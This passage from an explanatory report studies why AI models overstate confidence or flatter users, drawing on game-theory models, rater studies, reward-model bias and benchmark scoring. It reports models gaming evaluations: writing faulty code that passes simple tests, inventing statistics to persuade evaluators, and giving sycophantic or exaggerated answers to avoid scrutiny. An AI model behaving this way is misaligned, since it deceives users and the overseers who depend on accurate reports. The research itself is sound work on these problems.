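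D(Q, P) is the relative entropy, which measures how much the distribution of the model's answers, Q, differs from that of a model as good as advertised, P. The other two terms are the penalty from being checked, where v may depend on the answer. Even an honest answer tends to be farther from the truth than the advertised model's would be, and D₀, which is 1.20 in this example, is the average penalty when a check exposes this. The last term is the penalty for distortion, where t is the model's own estimate, r is the estimate it reports, and w is the variance that would remain in the advertised model's estimate, here 0.1.

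Suppose the user checks one in five answers, regardless of their content. The table shows the loss from three policies. Each policy is described by the answer the model would give when its honest answer is 3%.

| Answer | Looking unlike the advertised model | Exposure of lower precision | Exposure of distortion | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00% (honest) | 0.072 | 0.239 | 0 | 0.311 |
| 3.19% (best policy) | 0.014 | 0.239 | 0.017 | 0.270 |
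| 3.34% (same spread as advertised) | 0 | 0.239 | 0.058 | 0.297 |

The best policy moves every answer about 19% farther from the user's expectation than the model's own estimate. The exaggeration is about 34% if she checks no answers and still about 7% if she checks every one. As in the illustration with raters, this happens because the penalty for a distortion depends on its square, so a small departure from honesty carries almost no penalty.

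### When users check only what surprises them

People may be more likely to check an answer that surprises them, and this can reverse the result. Every check hurts the weaker model, even when its answer is honest. In the growth example, checking an honest answer lowers the user's log odds that the model is as good as advertised by 1.20 on average, equivalent to dividing the odds by about 3.3. The company therefore gains by moving answers toward what the user expects, because she is less likely to check those.

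Cheng and Reshidi give an example with an advertised precision of 0.97 and a domain precision of 0.3. The user never checks an answer that exactly matches her expectation, and the share she checks rises toward a quarter as answers become more surprising. Under the best policy, the model is sycophantic when its own estimate is close enough to her expectation, which happens about 85% of the time, and exaggerates otherwise. If she instead checked a quarter of all answers, regardless of how surprising they were, the model would exaggerate every answer by about 19%.

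In the growth example, Cheng and Reshidi's condition guarantees some sycophancy if the verification rate rises by more than about 25 percentage points and rises steeply enough near the user's expectation. They also prove that truthful reporting is not optimal for the company under any pattern of checking, though more checking can reduce the distortion or change its direction.

Prendergast's employee agreed with the boss because his pay rewarded agreement. Here sycophancy is a way of avoiding scrutiny, so a developer would still have a reason to produce it even if training stopped rewarding agreement. The problem should also be larger on some topics than others. If the model is as good on tax as advertised, it has no weakness to hide. If it knows almost nothing about tax, its honest answers are all close to what the user expects, and it has to exaggerate most of them to look well informed.

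A user who only wants an accurate estimate has less reason to check a bold answer, because it is more likely to have come from a good model. Cheng and Reshidi show that checking surprising answers makes sense when mistakes harm her more the farther an answer is from what she expected, for instance because her boss will blame her only for errors that led her to change course.

The result also depends on the company being able to set a fixed policy that users know. Cheng and Reshidi argue that this assumption fits AI companies, which can't consider each question as it arrives but can decide during training how a model turns evidence into answers. A released model does follow a fixed policy until the next update, but users see only a few of its answers and may never learn what that policy is.

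A model that is still learning may behave differently. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) put a simple reinforcement-learning program in place of Crawford and Sobel's adviser, who wants the listener to choose a higher figure than is right for her. The program keeps a running estimate of the reward from each message in each situation and favours the messages with the highest estimates. The listener always knows its current policy, but she can't tell when a message is an experiment, so the program never learns how she would respond if she knew about the change. Calvano and colleagues conclude that such a program can engage only in cheap talk. It can't commit to a policy as Cheng and Reshidi's company does.

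They also prove that when the two sides' interests differ, the program never settles on a stable policy. In their simulations it keeps inflating its messages and the listener keeps adjusting, yet she learns more than she would in any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. The program exaggerates in the direction of its own interests rather than overstating its confidence, and it is far simpler than a language model. But the result shows that an equilibrium can be a poor guide to what training produces. Cheng and Reshidi's theory probably fits a developer choosing between finished versions of a model better than the day-to-day effect of raters' choices.

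### Why the two papers disagree, and what they imply about confidence

The two results disagree less than they seem to, because they are about different speakers. In Hörner and Onuchic's result, the informed chatbot is the truthful one. Cheng and Reshidi assume that a model as good as advertised is truthful, and ask what a weaker model should say.

In both papers, the weaker source imitates the stronger one. The chatbot with no information about dams has a best estimate of 50% for every country, but in the rater's best equilibrium it gives figures from across the whole range because the informed chatbot does. This counts as exaggeration under Cheng and Reshidi's definition. Without checks, the weaker model in their paper also spreads its answers exactly as widely as the model it imitates.

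The papers differ on what can restrain a source that wants to look informed. Hörner and Onuchic's rater has a hunch of her own on every question, regardless of the chatbots' answers, and can decide how to break ties. The reward for Cheng and Reshidi's company, as for Ottaviani and Sørensen's expert, is the user's opinion itself, so the user has no such choice. If she checks only surprising answers, her evidence also depends on the model's answer, and this dependence makes sycophancy worthwhile.

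Both papers model a chatbot that cannot state how sure it is. They explain which answer it gives, so on their own they can account for exaggeration, pandering and sycophancy, but not overprecision.

Their assumptions suggest what would happen if answers came with ranges. In the growth example, a model as good as advertised would always give a 90% range of 0.52 points either side of its estimate. The weaker model's honest range is 1.16 points either side, which would immediately reveal that it was weaker, so the company would have it announce the narrower range. If no answers were checked and research pointed to 4%, the model would forecast 3.34%, with a range from 2.8% to 3.9%. Given the model's information, growth has a 49% chance of falling inside that range. Checking every answer would raise the chance only to 54%, because the user would still recognise the weaker model by its wider range.

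Cheng and Reshidi don't prove this, and it relies on the advertised model being equally sure of every answer. A real model's confidence varies from question to question, so a weaker model would have to imitate the whole pattern. Suppose a calibrated model is right 90% of the time, and its stated confidence therefore averages 90%. A model that is right 60% of the time and imitates that pattern will be overconfident by 30 points on average, as the merger adviser was when she claimed 90%.

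Imitation and a simple preference for confidence among raters lead to different predictions. If raters just give extra credit for sounding sure, the overstatement is b/(2vλ), so it should be about the same on any two topics that raters check equally often, except where the model is already close to certainty. If a weaker model is imitating a stronger one, its overconfidence should be greatest on the topics where it falls farthest short of the stronger model.

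## Do people reward AI systems for sounding sure?

People penalize AI systems for sounding unsure, but there is less evidence that they reward claims of certainty. Raters tend to reject hedged answers and miss more mistakes in assertive ones. Users trust a plain answer about as much as one that begins "I'm certain", and they are less satisfied with a refusal than with a false answer. Yet hedges can help users reject mistakes if only the wrong answers are hedged.

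These findings come from ratings, votes, stated trust and decisions about whether to accept an answer. They don't show what people would pay for or which system they would use again, so in that respect they are weaker evidence than the experiments in which volunteers bought advice from each other.

### What raters miss

Raters can reward unwarranted confidence by failing to notice errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark errors in 900 texts, such as news summaries and how-to guides, and another to rate the texts' quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Refusals are also easier to spot. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, crowdworkers scored 0.94 when judging whether an answer was a refusal and 0.64 on whether it contained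 a factual error.

The researchers then gave several language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and themselves marked the errors in a sample of the answers. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more of them in authoritative answers. Cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones by the researchers' count, but more by the crowdworkers' count.

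The researchers knew what they were testing, so their own count may be biased. They also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and how highly raters scored it, but could not tell whether seeming assertive raised an answer's score or better answers came across as more assertive.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined choices that had already been used to train a reward model. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, so a text with a hedge won about 47% of the time. Texts with expressions of certainty won about 48% of the time, slightly more often than those with hedges but less often than plain statements.

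These differences are small, and the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways, because Zhou and colleagues did not compare the same text with and without its hedge. Still, the results suggest that the rater's bonus stops rising at a plain statement, rather than rising steadily with stated confidence as in the earlier illustration. If so, a model that estimates a 60% chance of merger approval would be rated higher for writing "The authority will approve the deal" than "The authority will probably approve the deal", but would gain nothing by adding "I am certain".

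Newer reward models also penalize hedging. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that every model tested scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one, and that the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged.

### Agreement is a different preference

Evidence that people reward sycophancy doesn't show that they reward overprecision, because a rater who likes agreement doesn't necessarily like confidence. Suppose a model believes a merger has a 60% chance of approval. If the user is sure that regulators will approve it, an agreeable model would overstate its confidence. If the user thinks the chance is 50%, an agreeable model would say 50% too, and so understate its confidence.

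Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) examined this preference for agreement in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and then estimated how each feature affected crowdworkers' choices. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, but truthfulness also helped.

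"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also describes an experiment in which crowdworkers judged a language model's answers to users who held one of 266 misconceptions. The crowdworkers chose between a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and one that explained the mistake. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes probably came from being persuaded rather than from wanting to be flattered.

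*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Meta, found a weaker and less uniform preference. It used a language model to grade answers from 0 (strongly challenges the user's claim) to 6 (explicitly endorses it), so a firm correction scores 0 however confident it sounds. The table shows how often the more agreeable answer won when the two answers' scores differed.

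| Dataset | Who chose | Equally agreeable pairs | More agreeable answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 40% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users voting on an open platform | 52% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 70% | 52% |

Some of this preference is reasonable, since a user who makes a valid claim should hear that it is valid. It is more worrying when the user is wrong. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer's win rate was 23 percentage points higher than its loss rate in Chatbot Arena, but slightly lower than its loss rate in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that how organisers recruit and instruct raters may explain such differences. A developer could therefore reduce the reward for sycophancy by changing who rates the answers and what it asks them to judge.

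Users may also be more willing to return to a system that takes their side. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people responded to an AI's advice about hypothetical conflicts. Compared with a baseline answer, a sycophantic one raised their stated likelihood of returning from about 4.2 to 5.0 on the study's rating scale, and their trust in the system's performance from about 4.7 to 5.1. Their belief that they were in the right rose more, from 3.5 to 5.5. Participants stated their intentions after a hypothetical conflict, and they may behave differently when they next need advice.

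### What users take from the wording

Users treat a plain answer from an AI much like a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions about obscure capital cities, along with just the opening words of an AI's answer to each. They asked whether people would rely on the AI or look the answer up. People chose to rely on the AI nearly 90% of the time when it began with an expression of certainty, and nearly as often when it began with "The answer is". When it hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

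This makes the raters' preference for plain statements more serious. Users will read certainty into an answer that leaves out the doubt, so a model can mislead them without claiming to be certain.

Longer explanations also make people trust an AI's answers more. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that an AI's answer was right, varying how sure the AI said it was and how much it explained. People trusted answers with "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. They also gave higher probabilities when the explanation was longer, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right answer and one wrong one, they would have rated the right answer higher about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no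 explanation, compared with 50% by guessing.

The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better, at 75% to 78%. The models' ordinary explanations did not convey this information. But Steyvers and colleagues measured belief in an answer, and a user might believe a long answer more without preferring the system that gave it.

The wording of a hedge also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which people relied less on an AI when it was wrong if it said "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal statement that there was some uncertainty was less effective. This resembles Gaertig and Simmons's finding that human advisers lost standing when they said they were unsure of themselves, but not when they gave an uncertain forecast.

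More confidence doesn't always persuade people more. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to rate on a slider how strongly they believed a claim, before and after reading an AI response. The responses varied in detail and confidence. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Highly confident responses also moved people toward the AI's view, but led fewer of them to change sides. The study measured persuasion, so it doesn't show which tone people would choose in an assistant.

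### Why refusing is costly

Refusing to answer is the most extreme way for a model to admit uncertainty, and users dislike it more than a false answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, with a mix of true and invented answers. Most participants also saw two or four refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5.

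Unexplained refusals received an average rating of only 1.2, whether they were rare or common. Adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised the rating to 1.9 when there were two refusals, but had no clear effect when there were four. On average, people rated invented answers roughly 1.6 points above refusals and only about 0.75 points below true answers, though they judged the invented answers less accurate than the true ones.

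Training on these ratings would reward a model for answering even when it was certain it was wrong, because people were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals. Refusing some questions also did not lead people to rate a system's other answers as more accurate than those from a system that never refused.

Nahar and colleagues paid participants a flat fee and measured their satisfaction without requiring them to act on anything they read. Someone who had followed an invented answer about medicine or tax might have preferred the refusal. In the earlier shopping experiment, people's ratings of a misleading chatbot fell sharply once they learned whether the product met their needs.

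### When users accept uncertainty

Users can benefit from hedges that reliably mark wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues tested this in a 50-round trivia game. Players gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing if they chose to look the answer up. When the AI sounded certain only on correct answers and hedged only on wrong ones, players made the right choice 97% of the time.

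Another group saw five confident mistakes during the first 20 rounds. They made the right choice 76% of the time in those rounds and 86% in the remaining 30, when the AI's wording was reliable again. A third group saw five correct answers with unnecessary hedges. They chose correctly only 66% of the time at first, but later recovered to 98%. Unwarranted confidence did more lasting damage than unwarranted doubt, at least in these small groups of players, who competed for points rather than money.

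There is also some evidence that people like well-expressed uncertainty. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu and others in which it produced more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than low or excessive confidence did.

Better information about uncertainty doesn't always lead to better decisions. Steyvers and colleagues used their data to simulate an AI whose wording matched its internal confidence. People's trust followed the AI's accuracy more closely, but their own answers were no more accurate. The questions were difficult, and people who rejected the AI's answer usually had no better answer of their own. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

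Showing people an AI's uncertainty can discourage them from checking its answers. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people difficult medical questions, an AI's answers, and the chance to search the web. Some saw how uncertain the AI was about each step in its reasoning, and they checked outside sources less than people who saw no uncertainty. Others saw doubtful words highlighted, which made them agree with the AI more often. Neither display reliably improved accuracy. With human advisers, people checked less when the adviser was confident, but here they checked less when shown doubt, perhaps because they treated the display as a substitute for checking.

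*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) is the clearest recent test of well-placed hedging. Its 210 participants viewed recorded games in which a human told an AI which puzzle piece to place but couldn't see which one it chose. They took the human's role and said whether they would accept each move or intervene. The AI had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time.

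One group saw the AI's original messages. A second also saw a precise description of the piece the AI had placed. Two more groups saw the description together with hedges on some of the moves. For one, the researchers used the correct answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the other, they hedged the moves where the AI's own reported uncertainty was high. The last column of the table combines the two acceptance rates to estimate how often people made the right decision.

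| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| With a description | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| With a description and hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| With a description and hedges based on the AI's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% |

Acceptance of the wrong moves that the researchers hedged fell from 59% with the description alone to 34% with the hedge. Acceptance of right moves fell only from 79% to 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. So people still accepted most of the good moves from an AI that admitted doubt, and rejected more of its bad ones. However, the experiment measured what people said they would do after each move, not whether they would choose this AI over a more confident one.

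No real system could hedge this well, because that would require identifying which of its answers were wrong. In this sample, the AI's own uncertainty distinguished right moves from wrong ones no better than chance. Hedges based on that uncertainty were often attached to right moves, and people then accepted 49% of those moves, compared with 87% when they saw only the description. This honest hedging did not clearly improve people's decisions overall.

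## Does training on human preferences make models overconfident?

Training on human preferences can make a model overstate its confidence, but other kinds of training can too. Reward models give higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, and a model learns to claim near-certainty if its reward depends on the confidence it states. Ordinary preference training has a smaller and less consistent effect. Many current models state wrong answers as plainly as right ones, but testing a finished model can't show which stage of its training caused this.

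### What reward models prefer

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models favour confidence for its own sake. The researchers made two copies of an answer and labelled one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, whether the answer was good or bad. When the researchers put a high score on a bad answer and a low score on a good one, the reward models became much more likely to prefer the bad answer.

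The two copies were otherwise identical, so this is good evidence that the reward models are biased, but not that raters are. Leng and colleagues point out that the training data for reward models generally lack confidence scores, so the bias must come from something else in the data, perhaps a link between low scores and poor work. Zhou and colleagues found that raters' actual choices disfavored hedged texts only slightly. The test also compared extremes, and a reward model that scores confidence of 9 out of 10 above 2 out of 10 may distinguish much less between 90% and 60%.

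### Before and after training

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included an early comparison of the model's calibration curves before and after post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that report as evidence that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training hurts calibration even when it improves accuracy.

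Post-training has several stages, so comparing a model before and after it can't show which stage harms calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one small model: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This points to the preference stage, although in only one family of models.

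Leng and colleagues varied the preference stage itself by training Llama3-8B, a small open model, with one reinforcement-learning algorithm while changing the reward model's input. The table shows their results averaged over six tests in which the model answered directly and stated its confidence. To find the *calibration error*, researchers group answers by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If the model was overconfident in every group, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus this error.

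| Version of the model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 51.5% | 42.6 | 94.1% |
| Ordinary reward model, no requests for confidence scores | 54.1% | 41.1 | 95.2% |
| Ordinary reward model, some requests for confidence scores | 53.8% | 45.9 | 99.7% |
| Corrected reward model, some requests for confidence scores | 54.4% | 37.5 | 91.9% |

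Ordinary training made the model slightly more confident, but its accuracy rose more, so its calibration error fell. In another version, some training prompts asked for a confidence score and the reward model's input included that score. The model's confidence then rose to almost 100%. On school mathematics problems, this version was right 10% of the time and had a calibration error of 90 points, which is possible only if it gave 100% confidence every time.

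The researchers then retrained the reward model to prefer high scores on good answers and low scores on bad ones. With the same prompts, the model became less confident than it had been before reinforcement learning. Changing only the reward model removed the increase, which is strong evidence that the reward model's bias caused it. But the model was already about 43 points too confident before reinforcement learning, so the preference stage can't explain most of its overconfidence.

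Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary preference training worsens calibration, but their figures are mixed. With Llama3-8B, the calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons. With Mistral-7B, another small model, the error rose in five of six tests of direct answers, but never by more than two points. These tests measure only the confidence scores a model gives when asked. In ordinary conversation a model rarely gives a score, but its hedges and tone are always part of the text that a reward model evaluates.

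### Training for an audience

Training on approval can also make wrong answers more convincing without changing the model's stated confidence. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each argument or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

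| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model fitted to users' votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model fitted to judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The researchers designed the reward for programs to imitate human judgments rather than use them directly, after a pilot study in which people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. The trained model learned to write faulty programs that passed such tests. Its programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on the tests even more.

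In one published example, the original model and the trained model both open with "I think Answer B is right", though Answer B is wrong. The trained model then supports the claim with invented statistics, a change that counting hedges would not reveal.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. Their explanations were generally unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure, because the reward depended only on the answer. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, led the other models to mislead people.

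El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, all played by another language model. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. After training, the share of sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9% to as much as 1.4% for one model and from 2.3% to 2.6% for the other. Disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other. El and Zou measured falsehood rather than stated confidence, and their results suggest that competing for approval often, but not always, makes a model less truthful.

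### Models in use

OpenAI trained its sycophantic April 2025 update of GPT-4o partly by rewarding the model for users' thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later explained that the update had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that testers had instructions to focus on tone and style but no explicit instructions about sycophancy.

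OpenAI made these changes together, so the episode can't show how much the ratings mattered. It is also evidence of sycophancy rather than overprecision.

More recent studies measure how confident models sound when they are wrong. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five models with public weights 142 factual questions. They found no hedge in 75.3% of the wrong answers. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers claimed certainty, with words such as "definitely". Another 73.2% were plain statements or had mild qualifiers such as "likely", which the researchers didn't count as hedges.

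Raters seem to prefer this style, but the study doesn't show that their preferences caused it. The researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may also have discouraged hedging. Newer models may hedge more. Google's Gemma 3 gave 80.9% of its wrong answers without a hedge, compared with 60.8% for Gemma 4.

The models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, so hedged answers were more likely to be wrong. But a user who trusted every unhedged answer would still have been wrong 40% of the time.

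The researchers also removed a key detail from each question, turning a question about Geronimo, for example, into "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for complete questions. Yet they hedged 27% of these wrong answers and 22% of the wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could easily be chance.

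In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models short exam answers about happiness written by three students aged 17, 28 and 45. The models had to match each answer to its writer and state their confidence as a number.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | −27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | +10 |
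| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | +1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | +38 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | +60 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +65 |

For five of the six models, answers given with higher confidence were no more likely to be correct. A user could judge an answer better by knowing which model gave it than by looking at its stated confidence. On average, some models were overconfident and others, including the most accurate one, were underconfident, and the size of the error varied.

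Three texts are too few to show how well calibrated a model is. These three are also unusual, because the youngest student wrote the most formal answer and the oldest the most casual. Even a model that is well calibrated overall would look overconfident on questions where the usual clues mislead. Lee collected the data in July 2026, and developers have released newer models since.

### Overconfidence without approval

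Rewards for checked correctness can also make a model too sure. Suppose a model studies records of many mergers that look alike, and the authority approved 60% of them. If the model learns by predicting the text of these records, its best policy is to give "approved" a probability of 60%. Now suppose the developer instead gives it one point for every correct prediction. If the model writes "approved" with probability p, its expected reward is

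0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

The model's expected score is highest when p, the probability that it writes "approved", is 1. But if the model always predicts approval, p no longer reflects how likely approval is.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compare the main training methods in *Know When You're Wrong*. They argue that training a model to predict the data tends to calibrate it, because its probabilities come to match frequencies in the data. Reward optimisation, they argue, tends to make the model overconfident because it keeps shifting probability toward any answer with even a slight advantage.

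The researchers tested the theory on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using the same training questions for each method. No human rated the answers. Even for DPO, they built the pairs themselves, with a correct answer as the preferred one and a wrong or empty answer as the rejected one.

| Version of the model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 16.3 |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 82.0% | 3.4 |
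| Reinforcement learning for correctness | 80.6% | 13.5 |
| DPO with constructed pairs | 81.3% | 11.7 |

Fine-tuning repaired the released model's calibration, while more reinforcement learning mostly didn't. Xie and colleagues attribute the small improvement after reinforcement learning to higher accuracy. Because the released model had already gone through reinforcement learning, the experiment doesn't show that such training caused the original miscalibration.

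They also measure confidence in a way that users never see. For multiple-choice questions, they use the probability the model assigns to its answer, and for open questions, the probability that it would reply "yes" if asked whether its answer was correct. These probabilities became extreme in both directions. In one group of trivia answers, the model trained by reinforcement learning gave each about a 1% chance of being correct, but 44% of them were.

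The choice of training algorithm also affects calibration. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method that Xie and colleagues used, scores several answers to the same question, subtracts the average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports an experiment in which models learned to predict random events with known probabilities. Under GRPO, they gave the highest available probability to any event with a true chance above 50% and the lowest to any event with a chance below 50%. Removing the division made the predictions well calibrated, as did using either of two other algorithms.

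Brier's rule helps explain why the division matters. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and a group of forecasts lies close to 70%. The highest forecast scores best when the event happens, which pushes later forecasts up, and the lowest scores best when it doesn't, which pushes them down. Without the division, upward pushes come 70% of the time with a relative strength of 0.3, and downward pushes come 30% of the time with a relative strength of 0.7, so they balance. The division makes every push about equally strong, so the more frequent upward pushes raise the forecasts above 70%. The merger adviser faced the same incentive when only her rank mattered.

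Models trained on problems with known solutions can also overstate their confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports severe overconfidence in the scores stated by one such model, trained with GRPO. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the usual form of this training, in which a given answer earns the same reward whether the model claims 60% or 100% confidence. This reward doesn't directly encourage the model to inflate its stated confidence, but it also doesn't correct confidence that was already too high.

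The conversational format may also contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites work showing that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies the same answer.

These findings weaken the claim that approval is the main cause of overconfidence. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that confident fabrication results from the structure of training on human feedback, which rewards satisfying answers and gives truth no weight. This explains the results of Wen and colleagues well, whose evaluators often couldn't recognise a wrong answer. But Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to choose truthful answers, and models can become overconfident even when no rater is involved.

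### How to isolate the effect of approval

Researchers could separate these causes by changing only the source of the reward. They would train three copies of the same fine-tuned model on the same questions, with the same algorithm and number of updates. Each copy would state its confidence with every answer. One would learn from the ratings of people who cannot check the answers, another from the ratings of people who have seen the correct answers, and the third from an automatic check of correctness.

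If only the first copy became more overconfident, the cause would be approval without checking. If only the first two did, people would be rewarding confidence even when they knew the truth. If all three did to a similar extent, reward optimisation itself would be the more likely cause. The researchers would also need to compare the copies on questions that all of them got wrong, because higher accuracy can hide a rise in confidence, as it did with Llama3-8B.

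Wen and colleagues came closest to this experiment when they replaced a reward that imitated human judgment with one for correctness. But they measured how often people accepted wrong answers, not the model's stated confidence.

### Internal and stated confidence

Models' internal probabilities often contain information about mistakes that their answers leave out. Xie and colleagues had four models from the Qwen and Gemma families answer trivia questions without access to sources. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one 78% to 86% of the time. Sadi and colleagues measured the confidence that models conveyed in their wording without being asked to, and the equivalent figure was only 56%. The comparison is rough because the questions and models differed, although the second study included other models from both families.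 Steyvers and colleagues found a similar gap.

A model can rank its answers well and still be badly calibrated. On the same trivia questions, the four models' internal probabilities had calibration errors of 18 to 41 points. Some of this error is easy to correct. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports a calibration error of 20 points for a model trained with DPO. A simple rescaling that made its probabilities less extreme reduced the error to 11 points, and further training to improve calibration reduced it to 2.

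Other errors may be harder to detect from a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that uses this activity, to find incorrect programs. The probe worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the model trained to pass simple tests. A different probe might do better.

A calibrated internal estimate also doesn't help a reader much if the model doesn't express it. DeVilling imagines a model that answers 35 of 50 questions correctly and is internally 70% confident in each answer, but states them all without qualification. A reader who trusts it will be misled 30% of the time.

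Asking a model to put its internal estimate into words may not be enough, because it may choose the wrong words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated forecasts and asked them to choose from a list of phrases such as "likely" and "very likely". The models often used a stronger phrase for a lower probability than for a higher one. They did even worse when describing how uncertain a forecast was. Supplying the exact figures didn't solve the problem, even though the models no longer had to estimate anything. The study measured whether the phrases were in the right order, so it shows that the models confuse the phrases, not that they consistently overstate confidence.

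## Do accuracy tests reward guessing even when no human judges the answer?

Tests that count only correct answers reward guessing, even when a program marks the answers against a key. A model that responds "I don't know" scores the same as one that answers wrongly, so guessing can only help its score. This encourages the model to answer questions it should decline, but not to sound more certain. If it states a guess as plain fact, the result is overprecision.

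### When a blank costs as much as a mistake

In an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), someone asks a model for a birthday it doesn't know. If it guesses 10 September, it has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, but if it says it doesn't know, it is certain to earn nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that when a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, *abstention* (declining to answer or saying one doesn't know) is never the best response, whatever the model believes. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that the incentive is stronger on multiple-choice tests, where a blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average. On an open question, a model needs at least some idea of the answer.

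*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the argument, describes two hypothetical models with the same knowledge. One indicates when it is unsure and the other always guesses, and the one that guesses scores higher on most benchmarks. For the 2026 paper, the researchers gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction always to make a best guess.

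| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
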